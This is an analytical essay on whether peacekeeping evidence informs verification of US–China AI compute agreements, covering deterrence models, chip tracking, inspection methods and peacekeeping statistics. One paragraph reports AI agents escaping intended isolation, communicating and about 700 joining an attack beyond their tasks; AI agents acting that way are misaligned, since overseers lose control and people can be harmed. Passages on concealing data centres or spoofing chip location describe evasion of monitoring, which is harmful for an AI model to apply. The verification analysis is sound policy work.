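If the penalty is 5, inspectors need to catch one violation in five, and if it is 2, they need to catch half. If it is 0.8, even perfect monitoring fails to deter cheating, because a cheater who is certain to be caught still ends up with 3.2, more than it would get by complying. Better monitoring cannot fix this, so somebody has to impose a larger penalty.

Monitoring without punishment can therefore sustain an agreement when the problem is fear, but not when one side would gain from cheating. Researchers disagree about which situation the United States and China are in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models AI competition as the temptation game, more commonly called a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. The risk of disaster from a badly controlled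 system has little effect on this calculation, because defeat by a rival seems immediate and loss of control seems like a later problem. *The Manhattan Trap* focuses on the danger of losing control. The two papers disagree mainly about how governments would weigh those risks.

The penalty for cheating does not have to come from an international body. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the only punishment is that the other country resumes racing. In its illustrative payoffs, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, joint compliance 2.5 and an open race 1.0. Successful cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 over compliance, while timely detection lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2. A detection probability of about 32% (0.7/2.2) is enough to deter cheating.

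However, inspectors have to detect cheating in time. Countries keep installing chips during a pause, so the later one of them starts to cheat, the faster it can catch up with a rival that has stopped. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started after two years. An inspectorate that took ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. Quicker detection costs more, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to 31.8 months.

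Fortna notes that peace is most fragile just after the fighting ends and tends to become more stable with time. A UN mission that gets through its first two years has usually passed the most dangerous period, but after two years of an AI pause, inspectors might be about to enter theirs.

Most of Fortna's evidence concerns fear and accidents, so it supports using observers in the mistrust game. It offers little support for using them in the temptation game. UN observers could only watch when Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, and Fortna concludes that peacekeeping alone will not stop deliberate aggression.

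### Strong states, hidden breaches and lasting harm

Most UN peacekeepers work in weak states, such as the Central African Republic and South Sudan, where they can sometimes impose penalties themselves. *The Evolution of Local-Level UN Peacekeeping* attributes their success to local people's belief that they are impartial and will punish whoever escalates a dispute. A UN battalion can fill that role between two quarrelling communities, but it could not do so in the United States or China.

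But strong states have admitted foreign inspectors. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The inspectors had no power over their hosts. Each country accepted them because the other did, which makes this a better precedent for a US–China agreement than any UN mission in a civil war.

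Peacekeepers also learn of violations more easily than AI inspectors would, because the victim of a ceasefire violation knows about it and complains. UN observers mostly respond to such complaints. An unauthorised training run has no obvious victim, so inspectors would have to find it themselves before they could judge it.

How hard that is depends on the size of the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes what an outsider could see of facilities of different sizes, measured by the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The table adds how long each facility would take to reach two possible limits, at the chip speed assumed earlier.

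| Chips | What is visible | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant; satellites can usually find it | 3 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 289 days | 79 years |

How hard a violation is to detect therefore depends heavily on the limit. Breaking a limit of 10²⁶ within a year takes a site that satellites would probably notice. Breaking the draft coalition treaty's limit of 10²⁴ takes only hardware that fits in a shipping container, given enough time. Limits will also tend to fall as training methods improve. The table also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried to conceal a site might hide 10,000 chips or even 100,000, although the larger number would be difficult.

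Some breaches of an AI agreement could also be harder to recover from than ceasefire violations. Armies can stop shooting and go back to their lines, and many ceasefires survive dozens of violations. An AI agreement could likewise survive a late declaration or a training run slightly over the limit. But if a developer trained a dangerous model and someone copied it, inspectors could not be sure of finding every copy. If the developer lost control of the model, the parties might have no chance to negotiate a remedy.

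Deterrence that is good enough for a ceasefire might be too weak for AI safety rules. At the 32% detection rate in Gan's model, a country expects to do equally well by complying or cheating, but if it cheated, it would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring, which is about four and a half times the most that the two countries would be willing to fund.

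An AI system may also break a rule without any government or company choosing to break it. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack outside their assigned tasks, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The nearest equivalent in peacekeeping is a unit that opens fire without orders. In both cases an investigation can persuade the other side that the government did not intend the breach. But while the threat of sanctions can push a government to supervise its developers more closely, it does not directly affect an AI system that is already misbehaving.

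### Tracking the chips

To verify a compute limit, inspectors would have to locate the chips, check what the declared ones are doing, and search for undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than trying to find secret data centres later. This is practical because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

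After a sale, a chip could report its location by answering coded messages from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. The main weakness is that someone could extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, which would let another machine answer in its place.

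Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the software version of this method as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no basic research. Ansari cites one estimate of under $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of US export controls, is less optimistic. It recommends combining these signals with physical inspections, but calls the cost non-trivial and warns that the method has significant shortcomings.

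The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could implement them. The law would cover exports, not an international agreement, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export enforcement to test methods that a later agreement might need. It describes remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established, while asking a buyer at short notice to return a randomly chosen chip would be new.

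### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors cannot tell from a chip's location what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Most other methods would need years of research. Physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so an agreement made soon would depend heavily on the host state's consent. More advanced equipment might later reduce the need for inspectors on site.

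Inspectors could check a facility's work by having the operator declare what its chips have done, confirming as much of this as they can, and working out whether the unexplained time would be enough for a violation. A data centre with 30,000 chips has about 11 million chip-days in a year. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, a breach takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so inspectors who could account for three-quarters of the time would have nearly ruled one out. If the limit is 10²⁴, a breach takes only 29,000 chip-days, and inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7% of the time.

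Confirming the declarations is the hard part. Inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work, but they would need a computer that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. Software can already identify AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, according to research that Ansari cites, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that pass in and out of a declared cluster so that inspectors could compare them with the operator's claims, but the method does not cover undeclared clusters.

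Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those an international treaty would need most are the least mature. Some of the ratings are:

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Whether declared chips are present | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is doing heavy computing | Usable now for rough checks |
| Chip location by software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
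| Proof of training | Whether a model came from the declared run | Needs research |
| Metering inside the chip | How many operations it has performed | Needs research |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Whether every required party agreed to a run | Speculative |

The proposal to build the rules into hardware has a serious problem, because metering inside chips could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. One version of a guarantee processor may be faster. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test it in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. Ansari argues that these devices don't have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

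### What arms-control inspectors have done

Past treaties give some guidance on how to divide compliance checks between machines and visits. After a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the rival state in 95% of cases. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution in 47% of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate.

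Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring 8 to 9 times as often as rival parties who inspected each other. The IAEA leaves cameras and seals in nuclear facilities, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests has a network of 337 facilities. The authors therefore recommend that an AI inspectorate rely mainly on continuous monitoring and visit when something looks wrong. Their figures show an association but do not establish that remote monitoring works better. A permanent institution can afford equipment that two rivals might not want to run together, and the treaties covered different weapons. Still, states have repeatedly accepted permanent institutions that monitor remotely between visits.

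The study found ten clauses that forbade interference with national surveillance methods such as spy satellites, and seven that banned concealment from them, all in bilateral treaties. A multilateral AI treaty that protected the use of satellites to find hidden data centres would have no precedent among the treaties studied.

Arms control is an imperfect guide as well. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Chemical weapons have hardly changed since the 1990s, so the inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work. AI inspectors would have to revise their procedures constantly. They would also be expensive to retain, because a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000.

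### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail, because smaller sites are harder to find but not much harder to monitor once they are known. They cite an inventory in which the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. Investigators could probably identify the owners of many of the rest, but perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for. That is more than thirty times the number needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 96 days.

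People may reveal what satellites miss. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence the methods closest to ready. They expect that devices on or near the chips can probably be evaded until research advances. Whistleblowers need a safe way to report, but no new technology. Whistleblowing works best against large projects, because a site with 100 chips needs few staff and a government can choose them for their loyalty.

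## Does peacekeeping work?

Peacekeepers make peace after a civil war considerably more likely to last, and large UN forces probably reduce the killing during a war. There is much less evidence that they produce a lasting political settlement. A mission can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, UN troops might keep the roads around a town safe for ten years without the government and the rebels reaching any agreement.

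Most of the evidence is statistical. Researchers can't observe what would have happened in Mozambique without the UN, so they compare many wars with and without peacekeepers and try to estimate how much of the difference in outcomes the peacekeepers caused.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

By the early 2000s, three studies of whether peace lasts longer with peacekeepers present had produced three different answers. Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004) examined 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars since 1944. War between the same sides resumed in 42% of the cases without peacekeepers and 39% of the cases with them. For UN missions alone, war resumed slightly more often with them (43%) than without them (40%).

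These figures are misleading because the UN does not send peacekeepers to conflicts at random. The resulting distortion is a selection effect. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 easy ceasefires, of which 20% would collapse without help, and 100 hard ones, of which 60% would. Peacekeepers halve the risk in both groups, but the UN sends most of them to the hard cases:

| | With peacekeepers | Without peacekeepers |
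|---|---|---|
| Easy ceasefires | 2 of 20 fail | 16 of 80 fail |
| Hard ceasefires | 24 of 80 fail | 12 of 20 fail |
| All ceasefires | 26% fail | 28% fail |

The peacekeepers have halved the risk everywhere, but the totals barely show it. Totals can also make peacekeeping look more effective than it is. If the UN sent useless missions to 80 easy ceasefires and 20 hard ones, 28% of those ceasefires would fail, compared with 52% of the ceasefires without missions, and the missions would look very successful.

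Fortna first checked where peacekeepers go. Peace is usually stable after one side wins outright, and peacekeepers went to only 11% of those cases. They went to just over 60% of the wars that ended in a treaty and 78% of those that ended in an informal truce. They tended to go where both sides could still fight and often had not signed a treaty. This suggests that simply comparing cases with and without peacekeepers understates what they achieve.

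Peacekeepers also rarely go to countries with large armies. Nigeria, Mexico, India and the Philippines all resisted having them in their own civil wars, even while taking part in missions elsewhere. Fortna found only one mission in a country whose army was larger than average for countries with civil wars, the enforcement mission in Iraq. Statistical controls cannot do much to correct for this, because there are almost no cases from which to learn what peacekeepers would achieve in a strong state.

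### Keeping the peace after a war

Fortna used a Cox proportional hazards model to allow for the differences between wars. The model estimates how much a factor changes the risk that war will resume at any moment, given that peace has lasted until then. It controlled for ten other features of each case, including how the war ended, how many people it killed, how long it lasted and how developed the country was.

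Fortna measured the effect of peacekeeping with a hazard ratio, where 1 means that peacekeepers make no difference and 0.5 means that they halve the risk of war resuming. For the years after the Cold War, she estimated a ratio of 0.32 for all peacekeeping and 0.51 for UN missions. For the whole period since 1947, the ratio was 0.68, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Few missions were sent to civil wars before 1989, and their main purpose was often to keep the great powers out.

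A hazard ratio is easier to understand as a chance of survival. If peace has a chance S of surviving some period without peacekeepers, and the hazard ratio is h, its chance with them is

S^h.

Suppose a ceasefire has a 10% chance of collapsing each year. Its chance of surviving five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That chance rises to 84% with a hazard ratio of 0.32, and to 76% with the ratio for UN missions. So even on these favourable estimates, about one in four such ceasefires would collapse within five years despite the UN's presence.

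These estimates attribute peace to peacekeepers only while they are in the country. When Fortna also counted peace that held after they left, the estimated reduction in risk rose from 68% to 84%. The lower figure is safer to rely on, because a UN mission often takes around six months to deploy fully (Zeng 2025, *In Search of Lost Peace*) and some ceasefires collapse sooner than that. Afghanistan's ceasefire of April 1992, for example, lasted until August. The second method counts a ceasefire that fails before anyone could have arrived as a failure without peacekeepers, which makes the missions that did arrive look more effective. Fortna also describes an error in the opposite direction, which is that the data probably omit many brief ceasefires that collapsed without peacekeepers because fewer outsiders were there to record them.

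The sample is also small. The post-Cold War analysis had 51 usable cases, and war resumed in only about 20 of them, which is little data for a model with ten controls. The estimates for each type of mission are even less certain. Unarmed observers appeared to cut the risk of war by 81%, lightly armed traditional forces by 86% and large multidimensional missions by 53%, but only the result for traditional forces was statistically significant by itself. The UN may also have sent its small missions to places that needed less help. Still, these figures are no reason to think that a mission must be large or heavily armed to help keep a peace.

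Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti approached the selection problem differently in *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (2008). They used matching, which pairs each case where the UN intervened with a similar case where it did not, and drops cases with no reasonable counterpart. The results then depend less on the form of the statistical model, because the researcher no longer has to guess how a mission would have fared in a kind of war that the UN never enters. They found that UN missions sent after a civil war prolonged peace, but that missions sent during a war did not help to end it.

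Matching can still only account for characteristics that someone has measured. If the UN sends peacekeepers where it senses that leaders are privately tired of fighting, and no dataset records this, the missions will get credit for peace that resulted from the leaders' weariness. Fortna's finding that peacekeepers tend to go where there is a truce rather than a treaty makes this bias less likely but does not rule it out.

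### Reducing the killing during a war

A mission that cannot end a war might still make it less deadly. To test this, researchers had to account for differences between missions. UN missions in African civil wars have ranged from 81 people in Uganda to more than 33,000 in Sudan, and a study that records only whether peacekeepers were present treats these missions as the same.

Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon studied the deliberate killing of civilians in sub-Saharan African civil wars from 1991 to 2008. In their 2013 paper, they found that larger numbers of UN troops and police were associated with fewer killings, while larger numbers of observers were associated with more, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Do UN Peacekeepers Stop Atrocities*. Armed groups may take unarmed observers as a sign that the UN is not serious, or they may expect a stronger force to follow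 and try to gain ground before it arrives.

Their next study, in 2014, examined battle deaths in all civil wars in Africa from 1992 to 2011, month by month for each pair of a government and a rebel group. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon report in *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars* that fighting between an average pair killed almost 22 people a month with no UN troops present and about 6 with 10,000 troops. A country with a UN mission had about five active rebel groups at a time, so the difference could be roughly 80 deaths a month. Extra police and observers made no comparable difference, probably because they seldom work between the two sides.

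This does not necessarily contradict Gilligan and Sergenti, who asked whether the UN's arrival ended a war. Hultman and colleagues asked whether more troops made a war less deadly, which can happen even if the war continues for years.

Kocher reanalysed the data behind the finding on civilians in 2014 and found little evidence that peacekeepers had affected violence against them. Chae, in *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*, quotes the central objection that declines in violence "typically led, rather than lagged" the arrival of peacekeepers. If killing fell before the troops arrived, their patrols could hardly have caused the decline. Kocher suggested that armed groups might have held back because they expected peacekeepers to come.

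Hultman, Kathman and Shannon published a response in 2015. Chae sides with them, noting that the results of their original study did not change when they included a variable for the Security Council's decision to launch a mission. Chae also cites Kathman and Wood, who found that larger troop deployments reduced violence against civilians after wars had ended.

The check accounts for armed groups that changed their behaviour when the Council voted. It accounts less well for groups that changed it earlier, during the negotiations, or for peace talks that both calmed the war and persuaded the Council to send troops. To separate the effect of the troops from that of the talks, researchers needed something that changed the number of peacekeepers for reasons unrelated to the war.

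### A natural experiment in the Security Council

*The Promise of Peacekeeping* (Carnegie and Mikulaschek, 2020) identifies a possible natural experiment in the way African states take turns on the Security Council. The Council's ten elected members serve two-year terms. One African seat alternates between Central and North Africa, and another between Eastern and Southern Africa. The Council's presidency also rotates monthly among members in alphabetical order. These rotations don't depend on how a particular war is going.

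However, African members of the Security Council do care about particular wars, especially nearby ones. The appendix to *The Promise of Peacekeeping* gives the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an example. Gabon held the Central and North African seat in 1998 and 1999 and pressed the Council to support African peace efforts. The Council authorised observers within a month of a peace accord, despite American scepticism. Tunisia, which took over the seat in 2000, had no comparable interest in the Congo, and in 2001 the Council endorsed a plan that cut the intended number of troops from 3,400 to 1,900. Cameroon, which had received many refugees from the region, took the seat in 2002, and the Council expanded the mission to 8,700 personnel.

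Carnegie and Mikulaschek used this rotation as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the supposed cause (here, the number of peacekeepers) and affects the outcome only through it. Their data cover 2,894 months of civil war in individual African countries between 1989 and 2014. They excluded West Africa because its seat does not rotate with another region's.

The calculation has two stages. The first estimates how many more peacekeepers a war gets when its region holds the seat. In one version of the model the answer is about 603. The second estimates how civilian deaths respond to that part of the change in peacekeepers which comes from the rotation. The estimate is 0.049 fewer deaths a month for each additional peacekeeper, or about 5 for every 100. Holding the seat therefore goes with about 30 fewer deaths a month (603 × 0.049), and dividing those deaths by the additional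 peacekeepers gives the effect of each one:

effect per peacekeeper = change in deaths ÷ change in peacekeepers ≈ −30 ÷ 603 ≈ −0.049.

Other versions of the estimate, without further controls, range from about 3 to 8 fewer deaths a month for every 100 peacekeepers. Ratner's *Peacekeeping Work* reports larger reductions of 12 and 17, so the exact size is uncertain. An ordinary regression on the same data gives a reduction of only 1 death per 100 peacekeepers, too small to distinguish from zero. If the UN normally sends more peacekeepers to the worst wars, we would expect the rotation to give a larger estimate, because an ordinary regression would miss some of the good they do.

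The crucial assumption, called the exclusion restriction, is that a region's turn on the Council affects killing only through the number of peacekeepers. If Cameroon also used its seat to obtain sanctions or start peace talks, and those efforts saved lives, the estimate would wrongly attribute the lives saved to peacekeepers. The Congo case shows why this is a concern. In June 2002, while Cameroon was on the Council, the presidents of the Congo and Rwanda met at a summit of Central African countries. They reached a peace accord in July, and Rwanda withdrew its troops in September. The summit might have happened whoever held the seat, in which case it would not bias the estimate. But no statistical test can prove that Council membership had no such side effects. Gilligan and Sergenti had argued in 2008 that instrumental variables were unsuitable for studying UN missions.

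The instrument also has to affect the number of peacekeepers strongly enough. Otherwise the calculation divides by a small and uncertain number, and a chance pattern in the deaths can look like a large effect. Economists often want the first-stage test statistic, which measures this strength, to be above 10. It is about 15 in the version described above but below 10 in many others, including some where it is 6 or 3. The estimates are also suspiciously large relative to the average of 45 deaths a month, since 30 fewer deaths would be a two-thirds reduction.

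The study leaves out the 1994 Rwandan genocide, which killed more civilians than were killed in all the other months in the data combined, so including it would have dominated the results. But a UN mission was in Rwanda at the time, so the results don't reflect peacekeepers' most catastrophic failure.

The appendix finds no sign that holding the seat makes the Council more likely to create a new mission, so the estimate mostly measures the effect of enlarging existing ones. Events in Ituri, a district of four million people in the eastern Congo, illustrate the difference more troops can make. In the spring of 2003, some 700 Uruguayan peacekeepers could do little more than guard UN premises and the people sheltering there. A European force calmed the district capital over the summer, and by November the UN had 4,500 troops across the district, with attack helicopters. When militias tested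 them, they stepped up patrols and searches instead of retreating to their bases.

Ratner reports that peacekeepers reduced killings by rebels but had basically no effect on killings by government forces. Fjelde, Hultman and Nilsson, whose work Chae describes, found a similar pattern in local data. Nearby peacekeepers reduced rebel violence against civilians but were less effective against government violence. Missions depend on the host government's consent, which gives them a reason to go easy on its soldiers.

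### Whether the peace lasts

Less killing this month does not mean the war is closer to a settlement. Zeng studied a much longer period, from 1994 to 2020, dividing Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across. Zeng excluded squares that saw neither deadly conflict nor peacekeepers, which left 2,924. Peacekeepers had worked in 516 of these. Zeng then compared changes in violence between squares with and without peacekeepers in the same country, a method called difference-in-differences.

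Conflict became less likely where peacekeepers deployed. The squares that received them had an average 19% chance of at least one deadly event in a year. That chance was about 9 percentage points lower in the year peacekeepers arrived than in the year before, and 21 points lower ten years later.

The peacekeepers may have caused little of the first-year fall in the chance of conflict. Violence was rising before they came, and the chance of conflict was also about 9 points lower two years before they arrived than one year before. The initial drop therefore only returned these places to their recent level, which might have happened anyway after a bad year. The larger decline in later years is harder to explain this way.

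Zeng's data also show the early decline that Kocher noticed, but only in the number of deaths. In the year before peacekeepers arrived, deaths were slightly lower than usual, other things being equal, while conflict was more likely. Zeng interprets this as a sign that the UN reacts to growing trouble but avoids the places where the violence is most extreme.

The results for deaths are less encouraging. Zeng estimates that peacekeepers in the main sample cut deaths by about 15% in their first year, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Eight to ten years after their arrival, deaths were significantly higher than the comparison predicted, mostly because of fighting that involved a government. Peacekeepers seem to have made violence less frequent, but the remaining violence could still be very deadly.

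Zeng attributes the later rise to the peacekeepers' departure. That is plausible, because they stayed in a place for an average of 5.9 years, so many had left by then. But the clock starts when they arrived, and some squares still had peacekeepers after ten years. The UN also chooses when to leave. If it pulled out because a war was getting worse or the government wanted it gone, deaths might have risen even if the troops had stayed. The safest reading is that whatever protection peacekeepers gave did not reliably outlast them. (Zeng also examines a UN offensive in the Congo, which bears on how much force a mandate should allow.)

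There was little economic gain either. Zeng used satellite measurements of night-time light to estimate local economic activity. The lights did not get significantly brighter when peacekeepers arrived, and they dimmed after the peacekeepers began to leave.

Séverine Autesserre, a political scientist who has worked in the eastern Congo, offers an explanation for why missions bring calm without a settlement. In *The Trouble with the Congo* (2010) and later work, she argues that the UN concentrates on presidents, rebel leaders and national elections, and neglects the local disputes over land and power that keep people fighting. A national peace deal does not settle local questions such as which of two villages owns a field.

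Nomikos (2019), in *Perceptions of Bias and Local Level Peacekeeping*, disputes part of this, documenting UN efforts to stop local disputes from escalating and presenting evidence that they succeed. The two positions can be reconciled, since peacekeepers may be good at calming local disputes when they try but still spend most of their effort elsewhere. Stopping a land dispute from turning violent also doesn't settle who owns the land.

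Lower violence has not automatically led to national settlements. *UN Peacekeeping, Terrorism and Negotiations* argues that large deployments of UN troops are not enough to bring governments and rebels to negotiate, even when they reduce battlefield fighting. The effect depends on how the rebels behave. If they use terrorism, the troops can unintentionally strengthen the rebels' bargaining position against the government.

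Some missions do appear to leave better political institutions behind. Smidt and co-authors combined data on the mandates, personnel and activities of every UN mission in Africa since the end of the Cold War. Countries whose missions had a mandate to promote democracy tended to become more democratic. But democracy is only one part of a settlement, and a country can hold better elections while an armed group still controls one of its provinces.

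### How much difference peacekeeping makes overall

Each of these studies looks at one way peacekeeping might help. Håvard Hegre, Lisa Hultman and Håvard Nygård tried to estimate the combined effect in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (2019). A mission that keeps a war small may also make it shorter, less likely to return and less likely to spread, so studying each effect alone could understate the total.

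"Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of Peacekeeping Operations" (Hegre, Hultman and Nygård, 2019) estimated how peacekeeping changes a country's chance of moving between peace, minor conflict and major conflict from one year to the next. It then simulated the years 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. In the most ambitious scenario, the UN spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates. Compared with a world without peacekeeping, major armed conflict fell by up to two-thirds and 150,000 fewer people died. That is about $1.3 million per life saved, before counting the other benefits of avoiding war.

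A simulation like this cannot be more reliable than the estimates it uses. If selection effects have inflated the apparent benefit of a mission, the simulation repeats the error in every country and every year. It also assumes that the UN could open missions in places where it has never had one, and that they would work about as well there.

Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the whole field in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and concluded that the link between peacekeepers and lower violence is remarkably strong, despite well-known problems with the research. They think the debate should move from whether peacekeeping works to how, when and why it does. They acknowledge the limits of current statistical work and want studies that help policymakers identify which practices, mandates and mixes of personnel are effective.

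Fortna wrote one of the studies under review, so the verdict is not wholly independent. But a regression on ceasefires, a matched comparison and a study based on the rotation of Security Council seats all point to a benefit, and their agreement is hard to dismiss because the methods have different weaknesses. The strongest evidence is that peacekeeping helps prevent a return to war. There is fairly good evidence that it reduces killing during a war, at least when the mission is large and rebels are doing the killing. There is little evidence that the benefits last after the peacekeepers leave.

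### What carries over to AI

The best evidence comes from conflicts where the sides had already stopped fighting and let peacekeepers in. The comparable situation in AI is closer to the game of mistrust than to the game of temptation. After civil wars, even modest missions, including unarmed observers, seem to have been enough to keep the peace, which adds to the case for AI inspectors who can report violations but not punish them. During wars, however, larger numbers of observers were associated with more killing of civilians. Similarly, inspectors sent to monitor an AI race that nobody had agreed to stop might achieve little, or even encourage developers to hurry before stricter controls arrived.

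The 68% fall in the risk of renewed civil war can't be used to estimate how much inspectors would reduce cheating on a compute cap. The data also include almost no strong states, so they can't show whether an international body could impose AI limits on a powerful government that rejected them.

Even where a government has agreed to a mission, peacekeepers have done much more to restrain rebels than to restrain the government. An AI inspectorate would often be investigating the host government or companies it favours, so it would be in a similar position to a UN mission facing government soldiers, where peacekeeping has a poor record. Reciprocal inspection, as at Votkinsk, might help, but the studies of civil wars do not test that.

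Zeng's results also suggest that planning for an early exit is risky. If peace depends on peacekeepers being present, a treaty that funds inspectors for five years may secure only about five years of restraint. States could find this out too late, since a government that meant to cheat would have good reason to wait until the inspectors had left.

An AI inspectorate would face its own selection effect. The first governments to admit inspectors would probably be those that already intended to comply, so a clean record among members would be weak evidence that inspections worked. Sending peacekeepers to wars by lottery would be unacceptable, but an inspectorate could easily choose some data centres at random for closer checks. If it found unreported training runs at 4% of the randomly chosen sites and 1% of the sites that operators had volunteered, it would know that the volunteered sites were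 not representative. It could also randomly vary how often it visited similar sites to see whether more frequent visits led to more accurate declarations.

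## Do stronger mandates bring better results?

More troops and money seem to improve a UN mission's results more reliably than wider legal authority to use force, which most missions rarely exercise. The main exception is a brigade that the Security Council authorised in 2013 to fight rebels in the eastern Congo. It helped defeat them within the year, but they later came back.

A "strong" mandate can mean three things. The UN Security Council may let a mission use force for more than self-defence. It may provide more soldiers, or better equipped ones. Or it may give the mission a long list of tasks, from disarming fighters to reforming the courts. Large missions tend to get all three, which makes it hard to tell which of them helps.

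Each study measures a different part of this mixture. Hultman and colleagues counted troops, police and observers, so their results concern mission size. Fortna compared types of mission, which differ most sharply in legal authority, although enforcement missions also tend to be larger and better armed. Hegre, Hultman and Nygård varied the budget and the type of mandate together in their simulations. Blair, Di Salvatore and Smidt, in *When Do UN Peacekeeping Operations Implement Their Mandates?*, looked at how many tasks a mandate contains and which ones the mission carries out. Zeng's study of the eastern Congo comes closest to isolating legal authority, because the mission there gained new powers before its reinforcements had fully arrived.

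### Consent and force after a ceasefire

In Fortna's classification, observer missions, traditional forces and multidimensional missions all depend on the parties' consent. Enforcement missions have Chapter VII authority and may do without it. Her counts for civil wars after the Cold War are as follows:

| Type of mission | Cases | War resumed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 9 (43%) |
| Observers | 7 | 1 (14%) |
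| Traditional force | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| Multidimensional | 7 | 2 (29%) |
| Enforcement | 12 | 5 (42%) |

War resumed after 6 of the 22 consent-based missions (27%) and 5 of the 12 enforcement missions (42%). These raw counts don't adjust for how difficult each case was, and one more relapse would double the figure for observer missions. But they provide no evidence that authority to use force helps. Fortna found that consent-based missions tended to go to the harder cases.

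Her later book covers 60 civil wars that reached a ceasefire between 1989 and 2000. Peacekeepers reduced the chance of renewed fighting within five years by 50 to 80%. Craig's *Pay for Peace* reports that this was true both of well-armed missions authorised to use force and of missions that the parties had invited to observe.

Fortna explains in History News Network's *Virginia Page Fortna* that most of the ways peacekeepers stabilise a ceasefire are not military. They reassure each side, contain accidents, and have political and economic leverage. In Mozambique, the UN paid rebel leaders not to go back to war, and government officials benefited when thousands of peacekeepers and aid workers rented houses and spent money. Both sides knew the money would stop if the war resumed.

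Matanock's *How Does International Intervention Work?* (2017) tested this idea on UN missions from 1989 to 2012. Incentives that depended on compliance with the peace process were more consistently correlated with a lower risk of renewed war than military coercion was. These incentives can be political, economic or legal, according to the later version of the study, *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?* (2022). Matanock tried to control for where missions go, but the correlation could still mislead if the UN offers incentives mainly where leaders are open to them.

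### Why simulations favour ambitious missions

Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2018), in *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They credit most of the benefit of peacekeeping to missions with a mandate to change the situation, and little to missions that only maintain the status quo. They estimate that if the UN had sent well-funded missions with robust mandates to most armed conflicts after 2001, it could have contained four or five of the six major wars of 2013 (Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iraq, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria).

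The scenario would have cost $17 billion a year, about twice what the UN was spending when the scenario was written. That is about three times the 2024–25 peacekeeping budget, which *Stick or Twist* (Watson, Street and Hartmann, 2025) puts at $5.59 billion.

Both findings can be true, partly because they cover different stages of conflict. Fortna studies the period after a ceasefire, when two wary sides need reassurance. Hegre and colleagues also include wars in progress, where a mission has to separate fighters or contain them. Hultman and colleagues found that troop numbers matter in those wars.

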